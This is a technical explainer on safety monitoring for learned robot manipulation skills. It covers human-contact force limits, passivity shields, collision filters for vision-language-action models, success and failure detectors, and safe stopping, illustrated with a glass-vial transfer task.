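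A robot needs time to react and stop, so limits on speed, stiffness or stored energy must apply before contact, with the force sensor as a backup. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives the same reason for pairing force monitoring with speed monitoring.

The contract can apply the strict speed limit only where contact is likely, such as in the last centimetre above slot B, because a lower speed near every surface would make the transfer very slow. This requires a good position estimate. If the monitor estimates the slot's position as a centimetre too low, the arm reaches the slot before slowing down.

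### Force limits for contact with people

The most widely used limits on contact with people come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2016. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, note that the 2025 revision of the robot safety standard ISO 10218-2 adopted its contact limits unchanged. DGUV lists the force limits, along with spring constants that represent each body region in a measuring device:

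| Body region | Sustained contact (N) | Brief impact (N) | Spring constant (N/mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | No higher limit | 150 |
| Face | 65 | No higher limit | 75 |
| Neck | 150 | 300 | 50 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 420 | 35 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 25 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 10 |
| Pelvis | 180 | 360 | 25 |
| Upper arm and elbow | 150 | 300 | 30 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 | 320 | 40 |
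| Hand and fingers | 140 | 280 | 75 |
| Thigh and knee | 220 | 440 | 50 |
| Lower leg | 130 | 260 | 60 |

Sustained contact includes clamping, such as when the arm traps a hand against the bench. A brief impact lasts less than half a second. The limits for brief impacts are twice those for sustained contact, except at the head, which DGUV wants designers to keep out of the robot's reach.

The robot has to stay within both force and pressure limits. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injury. The pressure limits come from a study that measured when pressure became painful for 100 volunteers. One point on the back of the hand has a pressure limit of 190 newtons per square centimetre. A gripper edge with a contact area of half a square centimetre reaches this at 95 newtons, well below the force limit of 140 newtons. DGUV finds that pressure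 is usually the limiting factor when a tool or workpiece with edges clamps a hand or forearm.

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, Zanella and colleagues work through the specification's model of a collision. The robot is a mass m_R that moves at speed v towards a body part of mass m_H, with a spring of stiffness k between them. When the spring is most compressed, both masses move at the same speed. Conservation of momentum gives that speed as m_R·v/(m_R + m_H). The kinetic energy lost up to this moment is

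½μv², where μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H).

A spring that pushes with force F stores F²/(2k). If all the lost kinetic energy goes into the spring, the highest permitted speed is

v_max = F_max/√(μk).

For a brief impact on a free hand, F_max is 280 newtons and k is 75,000 newtons per metre. Suppose the hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and the arm one of 3 kilograms. Then μ is 0.5 kilograms, and

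v_max = 280/√(0.5 × 75,000) ≈ 1.45 metres per second.

The corresponding energy is about 0.52 joules. The formula uses the relative speed of the arm and hand, so if the hand moves towards the arm at 1 metre per second, the arm may move at no more than 0.45 metres per second.

A hand that rests against the bench cannot move away, so μ is the arm's full effective mass of 3 kilograms. Applying the sustained limit of 140 newtons from the first moment gives a permitted speed of 0.30 metres per second, almost 80% lower than for a hand that is free to move. This calculation covers only the arm's momentum, so if the motors keep pushing after the impact, the controller has to limit their force separately.

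The arm's effective mass affects the speed limit most when the arm clamps someone. If the effective mass were 10 kilograms instead of 3, the limit for a free hand would fall only to 1.36 metres per second, but the limit for a trapped hand would fall from 0.30 to 0.16. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes the standard's basic method, which uses half the robot's total mass, and cites work showing that this is incorrect. It is better to use the reflected mass, which depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the collision.

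A permanent speed limit slows the robot even when nobody is near. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* therefore points to methods that switch modes according to distance. While people are far away, the robot moves quickly and only has to be able to stop before anyone reaches it. When someone comes close, it slows to a speed at which contact would be acceptable.

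DGUV still requires force and pressure measurements for contact situations where experience or simulation cannot supply the values. These measurements may rely only on limits that are safety functions, which excludes a learned skill's tendency to move gently. Meeting the limits for people would not protect the vial, because 140 newtons is more than nine times the 15 newtons in its contract.

### Passivity and energy limits

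An arm can also reduce contact forces by giving way. Under *admittance control*, the controller measures the contact force F and moves the arm as if it were a mass attached to a spring and a damper:

M·dv/dt + D·v + K·x = F.

M, D and K are the virtual mass, damping and stiffness, and x is the displacement from a reference position. When K is low, a vial that meets the slot slightly off centre can slide into place instead of pressing against the rim.

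*PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026) lets a VLA propose these three quantities, along with the target object and the stage of the task, but never motor commands. Changing the quantities can be dangerous because it can add energy. If the stiffness of the virtual spring jumps from 500 to 1,500 newtons per metre while the spring is compressed by 0.02 metres, the stored energy rises by ½ × 1,000 × 0.02² = 0.2 joules, which the arm can then release by pushing harder.

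A *passive* system never gives out more energy than it has stored or received. To keep the arm passive, the shield in PaCo-VLA processes each proposal in three steps, 250 times a second:

1. It clamps mass, damping and stiffness to fixed ranges.
2. In each direction, it checks that 2D − ΔM/Δt is at least 4, where ΔM is the change in mass and Δt the time since the last cycle. Raising the mass from 1 to 2 kilograms in one 4-millisecond cycle requires a damping of at least 127. If the damping is too low, the shield raises it, and if that is not enough, it reduces the increase in mass.
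3. It keeps an *energy tank*, a running account of energy. Damping pays into the account, and increases in mass or stiffness draw on it. If the account cannot cover a proposed change, the shield makes only part of the change.

In the example above, the stiffness change requires 0.2 joules, or 0.24 with the shield's safety factor of 1.2. If only 0.12 joules are available, the shield makes half the change, and the stiffness rises to 1,000.

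Cao and colleagues tested the shield with 1,000 deliberately bad proposals. None of the resulting settings violated the condition in step 2, whereas 50.5% did without the correction. Since the shield enforces exactly this condition, the result confirms that the software works as intended but doesn't measure how hard the robot pushes.

Cao and colleagues point out that passivity limits energy exchange but not peak force. In their simulated connector tests, PaCo-VLA had no passivity violations in 192 trials, but only 95.3% of the trials stayed within all the safety limits, so the other nine must have exceeded a force or torque limit. A conventional energy-tank controller stayed within the limits in 99.5% of trials but completed fewer insertions (26.0% against PaCo-VLA's 31.8%).

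A separate force governor therefore runs beside the shield. At a sideways force of 15 newtons it cuts the speed to 40%, and at 25 newtons it stops the arm. It accepts force readings up to 50 milliseconds old. In the stiff-contact example, the force could rise by 125 newtons in that time if the arm kept its speed, so the governor still depends on a slow or soft approach.

On a real AUBO-i5 arm, PaCo-VLA inserted a connector in 27 of 30 trials, compared with 18 for the energy-tank controller and 11 for a shielded controller that did not use task information from the VLA. None of the 90 trials crossed the governor's warning or stop thresholds. This is good evidence that the approach can work on a real robot, but with 30 trials, PaCo-VLA's true rate of threshold violations could still be as high as about 10%.

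The tank can also protect people directly. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) designs a controller to satisfy the specification's limit on transferred energy, F²/(2k). The design has to account for this limit from the start, because a tank that only keeps the arm passive may hold far more than the 0.52 joules calculated for a free hand (the tank in PaCo-VLA can hold 20 joules).

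### Collision filters on vision-language-action models

Researchers have also applied control barrier functions to VLAs that command movements directly. The four filters described here leave the VLA's weights unchanged and correct its movement commands before they reach the robot. Their main simulated tests all use π0.5, a general-purpose VLA, and the SafeLIBERO benchmark or an extension of it. SafeLIBERO adds household objects as obstacles to 16 manipulation tasks for a simulated Franka Panda arm.

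*VLSA* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) introduced both the benchmark and the first of these filters. A vision-language model identifies the obstacle most likely to get in the way. An object detector finds it, depth cameras measure its surface, and software fits the smallest ellipsoid around the measured points. A second ellipsoid represents the gripper. The barrier function is based on the distance between the two ellipsoids, and solving the quadratic program takes only 0.36 milliseconds per step.

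In simulation, the filter reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 82.9% to 31.1%. Task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the unfiltered arm often knocked over obstacles that then hid the target. Later researchers who reran the method measured collision rates of 27.0% and 30.8%, so the reduction is well replicated. Hu and colleagues also tried the filter on a real Franka Panda arm in two tasks, but they show the results on video and give no counts.

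The gripper provably cannot hit the obstacle if the system identifies the right obstacle and the ellipsoids completely enclose both it and the gripper. The remaining collisions occurred largely because these assumptions failed. The model sometimes identified the wrong obstacle, or the detector misplaced it. The software also discards the farthest 20% of the measured points as likely errors, which can make the ellipsoid too small. The filter covers only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit things.

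#### Covering more of the arm

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends the method with five ellipsoids that cover the gripper, wrist and forearm but leave the elbow and upper arm unguarded. With the same perception and controller, the extra coverage reduced collisions with stationary obstacles from 31.3% to 25.2%.

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, cover the whole arm and whatever it is holding. Their filter doesn't need to name a dangerous object. It divides the workspace into small cells, marks the occupied ones and solves Poisson's equation, which also describes electric potentials, in the free space between them:

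∇²h = f, with f < 0 in free space and h = 0 on every obstacle surface.

The solution is a smooth function that is positive throughout the free space, so it can serve as the barrier function for obstacles of any shape. The filter applies the barrier condition at several hundred points on the arm and the held object. Wilkinson and colleagues use a grid with three-centimetre cells for most of the space and one-centimetre cells around the task. Each update takes 8.5 milliseconds, whereas a uniform grid of one-centimetre cells would take 262 milliseconds.

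With the filter, collisions fell from 76.9% to 8.8%. When the filter ignored the held object, the rate was 23.3%, so a filter for the vial arm should cover the vial as well as the gripper. Overall task success rose from 49.1% to 55.5%, but the rerun of VLSA reached 68.1%. The two filters had similar shares of episodes that succeeded without a collision, at 52.1% and 54.4%, so most of VLSA's extra successes involved collisions. A laboratory may not want to count those successes.

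VLPSA assumes its sensors never underestimate an obstacle. It cannot protect objects its sensors don't detect, and a held object that slips in the gripper may leave the protected region. On a real Franka FR3 with two laser scanners and two stereo cameras, the arm twice put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace. This shows the system can run fast enough on hardware, but Wilkinson and colleagues report no collision rate for the real arm.

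#### Following obstacles that move

An ellipsoid fitted at the start is in the wrong place once someone moves the obstacle. Agarwal's filter tracks the obstacle in the camera image and shifts the original ellipsoid with it instead of fitting a new one. This assumes that the obstacle stays at the same height and doesn't turn much. At the largest displacement tested, 300 millimetres, tracking reduced the collision rate from 30.3% to 22.4%, and a version with perfect knowledge of the obstacle reached 18.4%. In 6 of 624 episodes, the vision-language model named the wrong object, and the filter protected that object instead of the obstacle.

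Over six conditions, five of them with moving obstacles, collisions fell from 65.6% to 27.3%, and task success changed little, from 62.9% to 61.4%. Agarwal counts any disturbance of more than a millimetre as a collision. A real SO-101, a small tabletop arm, touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed 11 placements with the filter and 13 without. This test was small, but unlike the other real-robot tests of these filters, it allows a direct comparison.

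*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to decide which objects are obstacles with less computation. In π0.5, one of the components that distribute attention over the camera image reliably concentrates on the object the arm is about to approach. The filter reads this signal at every step, exempts that object and treats all the others as obstacles. With moving obstacles, the collision rate averaged 26.9%, compared with 76.3% without a filter and 70.8% with an ellipsoid fixed at the start. The success rate was almost the same with the filter (69.1%) as without one (69.4%). With stationary obstacles, the fixed ellipsoid did slightly better, although it had the advantage of exact information from the simulator.

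The method assumes that a segmentation model, which outlines objects in the image, finds every relevant object and that the objects keep their shape. It covers only the gripper, and Park and colleagues tested it only in simulation. It also makes the monitor less independent of the skill. If the VLA reaches for the wrong vial, its attention is probably on that vial, so the filter exempts the object it should protect. A separate check of the target against the planner's request would catch this.

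#### When no action is allowed

The filters differ in what they do when the quadratic program has no solution. Park and colleagues' filter commands an emergency stop. Agarwal's filter records the problem and carries out the VLA's original action, so it stops protecting the obstacle when the constraints are hardest to meet. Wilkinson and colleagues let the arm depart from the VLA's planned path as far as necessary but never relax the safety constraints. Even so, they note that a fast obstacle may require the arm to retreat faster than it can move. An oversized keep-out zone can cause the opposite problem by leaving a robot unable to move.

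| Filter | Part covered | Main assumption about perception | Collisions without → with filter | Task success without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Gripper | One correctly named obstacle, fully enclosed and stationary | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Park and colleagues, moving obstacles | Gripper | Every object found, and the VLA's target correct | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% |
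| Wilkinson and colleagues | Whole arm and held object | No obstacle hidden or underestimated | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |
| Agarwal, six motion conditions | Gripper, wrist and forearm | One correctly named obstacle that does not turn or change height | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |

The rows are not a ranking, because the tests used different obstacles, step rates and definitions of a collision.

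All four filters correct movements that the VLA has already generated, which can push the arm into positions absent from its training data. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) describes a method that intervenes earlier. Models such as π0.5 gradually turn random numbers into a trajectory, or series of movements, and the method corrects the whole trajectory while the model is forming it. On SafeLIBERO's object tasks, it avoided collisions in 84.0% of episodes on average, compared with 74.8% for VLSA, and its success rate was 85.8%, compared with 80.3%. However, its episodes took about 306 steps on average, while VLSA's were limited to 300, so it evidently had more time to succeed. The method must also run inside the VLA's computation, which makes it harder to keep the monitor separate.

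#### No limit on force

Neither the four filters nor the trajectory method limits contact force. The filters work with distances and speeds and aim to prevent any contact with obstacles. But a robot has to touch the object it is handling, so the filters must exempt that object. VLPSA, for example, removes both the object to pick up and the place to put it down from its map of obstacles. In the vial transfer, those are vial A and slot B, where the contract's 15-newton limit matters most.

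Such a filter could therefore keep the arm away from the neighbouring racks, but it would not stop it from breaking the vial against the bottom of the slot. Preventing that requires either a second limit, on approach speed, such as the 0.02 metres per second calculated for a stiff contact, or a gripper soft enough to allow a higher speed.

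## How does the monitor know whether a skill succeeded?

When the learned skill signals that it has finished, the monitor must test the postcondition, which requires evidence about the vial itself. The motor controller provides almost no such evidence, because the joints reach the commanded pose even when the gripper is empty.

### A closed gripper is not a grasp

The measured gap between the gripper's fingers is better evidence of success than the command to close them, which shows only the intended action. If vial A is 22 millimetres wide, a gap of zero means that the fingers missed, and a gap of 22 millimetres means that something about that wide is between them, though it could be the neighbouring vial. A touch sensor can confirm that the fingers are pressing on something, and a camera image after a short lift can show whether vial A came up with them.

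Programmers sometimes test the wrong signal even in simulation, where software can read the exact position of every object. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the hand-written success checks of 142 simulated tasks. A language model compared each task's instruction with its check's code, predicted where the two would disagree, and built that situation in the simulator. A second model judged the resulting images without seeing the code. The audit found 61 defects in 49 tasks. Forty of the defects let an unfinished task pass, and 21 rejected a finished one.

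In one task, the robot had to place an object on a stand. The check required the object to be within 3 centimetres of the stand horizontally and the gripper's *command* to be "open". It passed while the gripper still held the object 21 centimetres above the stand, because the software had just sent the command to open.

Song and colleagues repaired the checks in three ways. They measured contact instead of reading the command, matched the conditions to the instruction, and required the conditions to hold for a full second. The one-second rule rejects a stack of blocks that meets the conditions while it is toppling. The old and new checks gave different verdicts on up to 9.1% of a policy's episodes.

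### Evidence that the vial has arrived

The vial contract's postcondition has several parts, and each needs its own evidence. The sensors below are examples.

| Condition | Possible sensor | Error it catches | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot B is occupied | Camera, or a switch in the slot | Vial left beside the slot | The arm may hide the slot, and the switch responds to any vial |
| The vial in slot B is vial A | Barcode reader | Wrong vial transferred | The label may face away from the reader |
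| The source is empty | Camera or switch | Vial never picked up | Someone may have put another vial there |
| The gripper is empty | Finger gap and touch sensor | Vial stuck to a finger | A light contact may be too weak to register |
| The arm has withdrawn | Joint encoders | Arm still supporting or blocking the vial | A calibration error shifts the measured position |

The contract requires all this evidence to date from after the arm withdraws. If the monitor combines a current touch reading with a camera image from before the release, it may report that the gripper is empty and the vial is upright in the slot, a state that never existed if the vial tipped over as the fingers opened.

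The combined results also help to locate the vial. If vial A is still in the source and the gripper is empty, the grasp failed. If the source, the slot and the gripper are all empty, the vial has probably fallen or is standing beside the slot. If the barcode reader finds vial A in slot B while the camera shows a vial in the source, either one reading is wrong or someone has added a vial, so the monitor needs to repeat the checks.

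Different tasks need different sensors. When the arm pours a liquid, its joints can move normally while nothing comes out, but a balance under the receiving beaker would show that the weight hasn't changed. The correct reading can also depend on the phase of the task. Resistance is normal while the arm tightens a cap, but the same resistance before the threads engage may mean that the cap is crooked.

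If the connection breaks before the skill's result arrives, the monitor records the call as "outcome unknown" until it has observed both fixtures again. Until then, the controller's log can narrow the possibilities. If the last recorded phase was "withdrawing", the arm probably released the vial, but the log contains only commands and joint movements, which do not show where the vial is. The monitor also needs fresh observations after its computer restarts, because a technician may have moved the vial while the computer was down.

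### Generated code that measures geometry

Writing a geometric test for every skill takes a lot of work. In *Code-as-Monitor*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) let a vision-language model write the tests. For "move the pan to the stove without losing the lobster", the model lists conditions that must hold during the movement, such as the pan being level, and at the end, such as the pan being above the stove. Other software finds the relevant parts in images from two depth cameras and reduces them to a few points, lines or surfaces. The vision-language model then writes a short program that calculates distances and angles between these shapes. One program accepts a pan tilted by up to 15 degrees.

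After that, the system only has to track the points and run the program, which is much faster than asking the model about each new image. If a test fails, the program stops the skill and returns the reason to the planner.

Zhou and colleagues compared their system with DoReMi, which repeatedly uses a vision-language model to check whether something has gone wrong. In a simulated stacking task where a suction cup often dropped blocks, their system succeeded in 88% of episodes and DoReMi in 77%. When the robot had to sweep half of the blocks into an area and stop, the rates were 75% and 17%. A test on a real arm is relevant to glass vials because it used transparent objects. Experimenters moved the objects during the grasp, and the rates were 93% and 67% over 30 trials each.

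In a simulated tea-pouring task with ten runs per condition, the robot succeeded in 10 to 20% of runs without a monitor but never with DoReMi. A monitor that makes wrong judgements can therefore be worse than no monitor. The generated code raised the success rate to between 30 and 50%.

These results measure how often the robot finished its task. Zhou and colleagues did not report how often the code missed a failure or raised a false alarm. The method depends on good views of the scene. Average success in a book-shelving task fell from 65% to 40% with one camera instead of two.

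### Vision-language models as judges

A simpler method is to show a model the instruction and a video of the attempt and ask whether the robot succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models this way on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the model recognises, so guessing scores 0.50.

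The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks where the outcome depended on contact between parts. A fully inserted peg and a partly inserted one may differ by only a few dozen pixels in an image of the whole workspace. A vial that sits two millimetres too high in its slot would be hard to judge for the same reason.

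When the images were ambiguous, the models tended to answer "success", which is the more dangerous error for a monitor. More reasoning did not correct this bias. Cropping the video to the region that determines the outcome raised the best model's score from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 judgements but made 160 correct ones wrong.

Training a model specifically to detect robot failures doesn't reliably help either. All five such models, which other researchers had trained, scored below most of the general-purpose models. Navasardyan and colleagues argue that earlier tests were too favourable because developers usually test a detector on data from the same source as its training data. Chen (2026) reports in *RoboJev* that a newer judge achieved a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 held-out episodes from a single model of robot. This suggests that a laboratory could train a good judge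 for its own arm and cameras, but it is little evidence of how the judge would perform on another robot.

Newer general models also process continuous video. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's model places video frames in the correct fifth of a task's progress 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. It identifies the moment of an event with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. That is precise enough to confirm that the arm has released the vial, but too slow to catch a falling vial.

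### Sentinel: warning before the end

A check at the end of a skill comes too late to prevent a vial from breaking along the way, so researchers have built detectors that look for signs of failure while the skill is running. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, an influential early example that combines two detectors because policies can fail in very different ways.

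The first detector looks for erratic behaviour. Many learned policies plan a series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap in time. A policy that is working well should plan roughly the same movements for the overlapping period. Sentinel samples many possible plans each time and calculates a distance D between the old and new distributions. The failure score is the running total,

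η = D₁ + D₂ + … + D_j,

where j is the number of comparisons so far. If the arm keeps switching between passing a rack on the left and on the right, the score rises quickly.

But a policy can also carry the vial smoothly to the wrong slot. The second detector therefore uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is making progress, based on the video so far, the task description and the elapsed time. The model took an average of 14 seconds to answer, which is acceptable when an arm has stalled but far too slow when a grip is slipping.

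In simulated tests where the robot mostly stalled or did the wrong thing consistently, the consistency check caught only 44% of failures, while the two detectors together caught 93%. In twenty runs of a real robot pushing a chair, ten of which failed, the consistency check caught eight failures and the vision-language model caught nine. Together they caught all ten and raised one false alarm. Agia and colleagues note that Sentinel aims to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them.

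### Conformal calibration, step by step

A failure score needs a threshold. *Conformal calibration* sets the threshold from successful runs so that the false-alarm rate stays below a chosen level:

1. Run the skill until it has succeeded M times under normal conditions, and keep these runs out of the detector's training data.
2. Record the highest failure score in each run.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate δ, such as 5%.
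4. Sort the M scores from lowest to highest, and use score number k as the threshold, where k = ⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉. The brackets mean "round up".
5. In later runs, raise an alarm as soon as the score exceeds the threshold.

With 19 successful transfers and δ = 5%, k is 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. If the next successful transfer comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. It causes a false alarm only if it is the highest, which has a 1 in 20 chance. With 99 transfers, k is 95, and the threshold is the fifth-highest score. Ten transfers are too few for a 5% guarantee, because k would be 11. Even with the highest of the ten scores as the threshold, the chance of a false alarm can be as high as 1 in 11, or about 9%. Sentinel's real-robot test also had ten calibration runs.

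Developers can use the method without knowing how the policy or the detector works. They can set one threshold for the whole run, as in *VLA-FAIL* (2026), or one that changes with time, as in *FailureSpot* (2026). A changing threshold helps if, for example, scores normally rise when the arm touches the slot. *VLA-FAIL* raises an alarm if either of two detectors does. The false-alarm rates can add up in such a design, so two detectors at 5% each may together reach 10%.

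The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector that never raises an alarm would satisfy it. It also holds only on average over possible sets of calibration runs, so one unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. Finally, it assumes that later runs resemble the calibration runs. A new type of cap or different lighting can break this assumption, and a learned skill is also most likely to fail under these conditions.

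*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first limit by including failed runs in the calibration. Its detector, VLA-TuG, uses the internal signals of a VLA. The calibration looks for thresholds that keep the false-alarm rate below one target and the early-detection rate above another, and it returns no threshold if the data cannot support both. It returned none in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated experiments, depending on the target. When it did return one, both targets always held on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40 to 86% of cases, compared with at most 21% for the standard methods. These percentages are rough because there were so few experiments, but they suggest that a laboratory should recalibrate before it gives the arm a new task.

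### Different policies, different signs of failure

The best warning signal may depend on how the policy generates movements. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) tested this with SafeContract, a tool that reads only a policy's output. VQ-BeT chooses movements from a learned set of discrete codes, Diffusion Policy gradually refines random numbers into a smooth movement, and ACT outputs continuous movements in batches.

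The results below are AUROC values. An AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode has a higher warning score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.50 is chance.

| Signal | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction reversals | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Consistency of direction between steps | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
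| Violations of a speed limit | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

VQ-BeT's failures were jerky and oscillating, so jerk was a good indicator of failure. Diffusion Policy tended to move smoothly and then stall when it failed, so jerk did not help detect its failures. Speed violations were a poor predictor of failure for all the policies. ACT failed in 19 of 50 episodes, mostly by making physically reasonable movements that did not accomplish the task. A speed limit is still needed to prevent hard collisions, but staying within it is poor evidence of success.

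Gupta concludes that engineers should match the monitor to the policy. The results support this for jerk, but direction reversals worked reasonably well for all three policies. VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy are easier to compare with each other than with ACT, because they did the same simulated task and ACT did a different one with a two-armed robot. Gupta calculated each signal over the whole episode, so the scores do not show how early a warning would come. None of the tests used a real robot. No signal in the table would detect an arm that moves smoothly and confidently towards the wrong vial.

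### Is the detector better than a clock?

High scores can also be misleading because many tests end an episode as soon as the robot succeeds but let a failed episode continue until time runs out. A detector that raises an alarm after a fixed number of steps can then separate failures from successes almost perfectly without using any sensor.

*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calibrated and scored such a clock in the same way as published detectors. On a simulated pushing task, the clock reached a balanced accuracy of 0.971, compared with 0.712 for FIPER, a detector that looks for unusual observations and uncertain actions. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of five tasks. In an experiment with 816 new episodes, Li and colleagues changed only the rule for ending an episode, and the clock's score rose from 0.500 to 0.965.

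They also re-examined Sentinel's published data. On the real chair-pushing task, the clock scored 0.90, versions of the consistency check scored 0.75 to 0.85, and the vision-language model scored 0.95. With only 20 runs, the difference between the clock and the vision-language model could easily be due to chance. In the simulated pushing tasks, after a quarter of the available time, the consistency check scored 0.49 to 0.63 on the runs still in progress.

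This matters for the vial contract because its 30-second limit already works as a clock. A failure detector is worth adding only if it warns well before that limit. FIPER does better on a measure that gives more credit to early alarms, and the clock never significantly outperformed it on that measure. But Li and colleagues conclude that no one has yet shown that visual detectors give useful warning when a failure begins.

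Podolinsky and colleagues test early warning more directly, by counting only alarms raised at or before the labelled time of failure. On their scale, flagging runs at random from the start would score 20 out of 100. VLA-TuG scored 39.0 on simulated skills absent from its training, compared with 30.1 for SAFE, an earlier detector that also uses internal signals. On new tasks with a real robot, VLA-TuG scored only 25.8 and SAFE scored 25.1.

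Detector rankings also vary between tests. *ActProbe* (2026) describes a detector that uses only the policy's proposed movements, and reports earlier and more accurate warnings than SAFE. But in the comparison by Podolinsky and colleagues, ActProbe did worse than SAFE on unfamiliar tasks in all five simulated settings. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts the consequences of the proposed movements before the robot carries them out, which could give the monitor time to act if the predictions remain accurate in unfamiliar situations.

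### What errors do over fifty steps

Detection is valuable because small failure rates add up. If a laboratory procedure has fifty steps and each succeeds 98% of the time, the whole procedure succeeds in

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

of runs. Now suppose that the monitor detects 90% of failures and the robot recovers from 80% of those. Each step then ends well with probability

0.98 + 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.9944,

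and the procedure succeeds in 0.9944⁵⁰ ≈ 76% of runs. Checking and recovery have more than doubled the success rate without any improvement to the skill itself. Of the remaining runs, about 16% of the total end with a failure that the robot has detected but cannot repair. In about 9%, the robot continues after a failure that the monitor missed. These may be the most harmful, because the laboratory could record a bad sample as a good one.

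False alarms add up in the same way. If the monitor raises one in 5% of steps, only

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%

of runs are free of them, and an average run has 2.5. If a false alarm only makes the camera take another image, this may be tolerable. If each one stops the robot until a person arrives, the procedure will hardly ever finish unattended. For 90% of runs to have no false alarm, the rate per step would have to be about 0.2%. A conformal guarantee at that level requires about 475 successful calibration runs for each skill.

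Most alarms would also be false. By Bayes' rule, if π is the failure rate, T the share of failures detected and F the false-alarm rate among successes, then

P(failure | alarm) = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

With π = 2%, T = 90% and F = 5%, about 27% of alarms would come from steps that failed, and the rest from steps that succeeded. As the skill improves, a larger share of alarms will be false unless the detector improves too.

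All these calculations assume that steps are independent, but real failures often have a common cause, such as a worn finger pad that makes repeated grasps slip. The recovery figure also assumes that a recovered step leaves no hidden damage.

### When the checker shares the policy's blind spot

A learned checker's main weakness is that it may fail in the same situations as the policy. If glare hides the rim of slot B, the policy may release the vial too early, and a checker that uses the same image may report that the vial is in the slot. A detector such as VLA-TuG is even more closely tied to the policy because it relies on the policy's internal signals, as does the collision filter that follows a VLA's attention.

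Adding more models that watch the same video helps only slightly. In FailBench, a majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best model alone, even though the errors of any two models overlapped by only 28% on average. On the contact-rich assembly tasks, the vote scored only 0.55. The images often don't contain enough evidence. Four of FailBench's sources also recorded force or sound, which may show whether parts made contact, but none of the tested models used these recordings.

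A physical switch under slot B doesn't depend on lighting or on a trained model. If the camera and the switch each miss 10% of misplaced vials and their errors are independent, only 1% of misplaced vials will get past both. If both checks used the same camera, close to 10% could get past both.

A second sensor also adds false alarms. If each sensor has a 5% false-alarm rate and the robot stops whenever either raises an alarm, more than 99% of fifty-step runs would include at least one false stop. When the sensors disagree, it is therefore better for the robot to observe again before stopping, at least if the vial is standing safely and the delay does no harm.

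Even sensors of different kinds can depend on the same mistaken fact. If a technician has put vial A's label on another vial, the barcode reader will identify that vial as vial A, the switch will confirm that the slot is occupied, and the postcondition will pass. Detecting the error would require measuring a property of the vial itself, such as its weight, and having a record of the expected value.

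## What should the robot do when a check fails?

If the force check fails while the arm is lowering vial A into slot B, the monitor can block the skill's next movement within milliseconds. But the fallback has to start with the arm still moving and the glass vial still in the gripper, possibly halfway into the slot.

### Why stopping is not always safe

The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three ways to stop. Category 0 cuts the power to the motors immediately. Category 1 brakes under control and then cuts the power, and category 2 brakes under control but leaves the power on. An arm carrying a vial usually needs category 2, so that the gripper keeps its hold.

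Even a controlled stop can drop the vial. If two fingers each press with force N, they can hold a vial of mass m while the arm brakes on the way down only if

2μN ≥ m(g + a),

where μ is the coefficient of friction, g is the acceleration due to gravity and a is the arm's deceleration. Take a 50-gram vial, a grip of 2 newtons and wet glass with μ = 0.13. Friction can then support 0.52 newtons. The vial weighs 0.49, so it stays in place while the arm descends at a steady speed. Braking at 2 metres per second squared raises the load to 0.59 newtons, and the vial slips. Braking at 0.5 would keep the load just under the limit, but from 0.25 metres per second the arm would need 62 millimetres to stop instead of 16.

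A stopped arm can also keep doing harm. Locking the joints keeps a hand trapped if the arm has pinned it against the bench, and a flask keeps heating if the arm halts before lifting it off a hotplate. Some machines have no safe stop. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, control a rod balanced upright on a motorised arm, and the rod falls if the motor stops.

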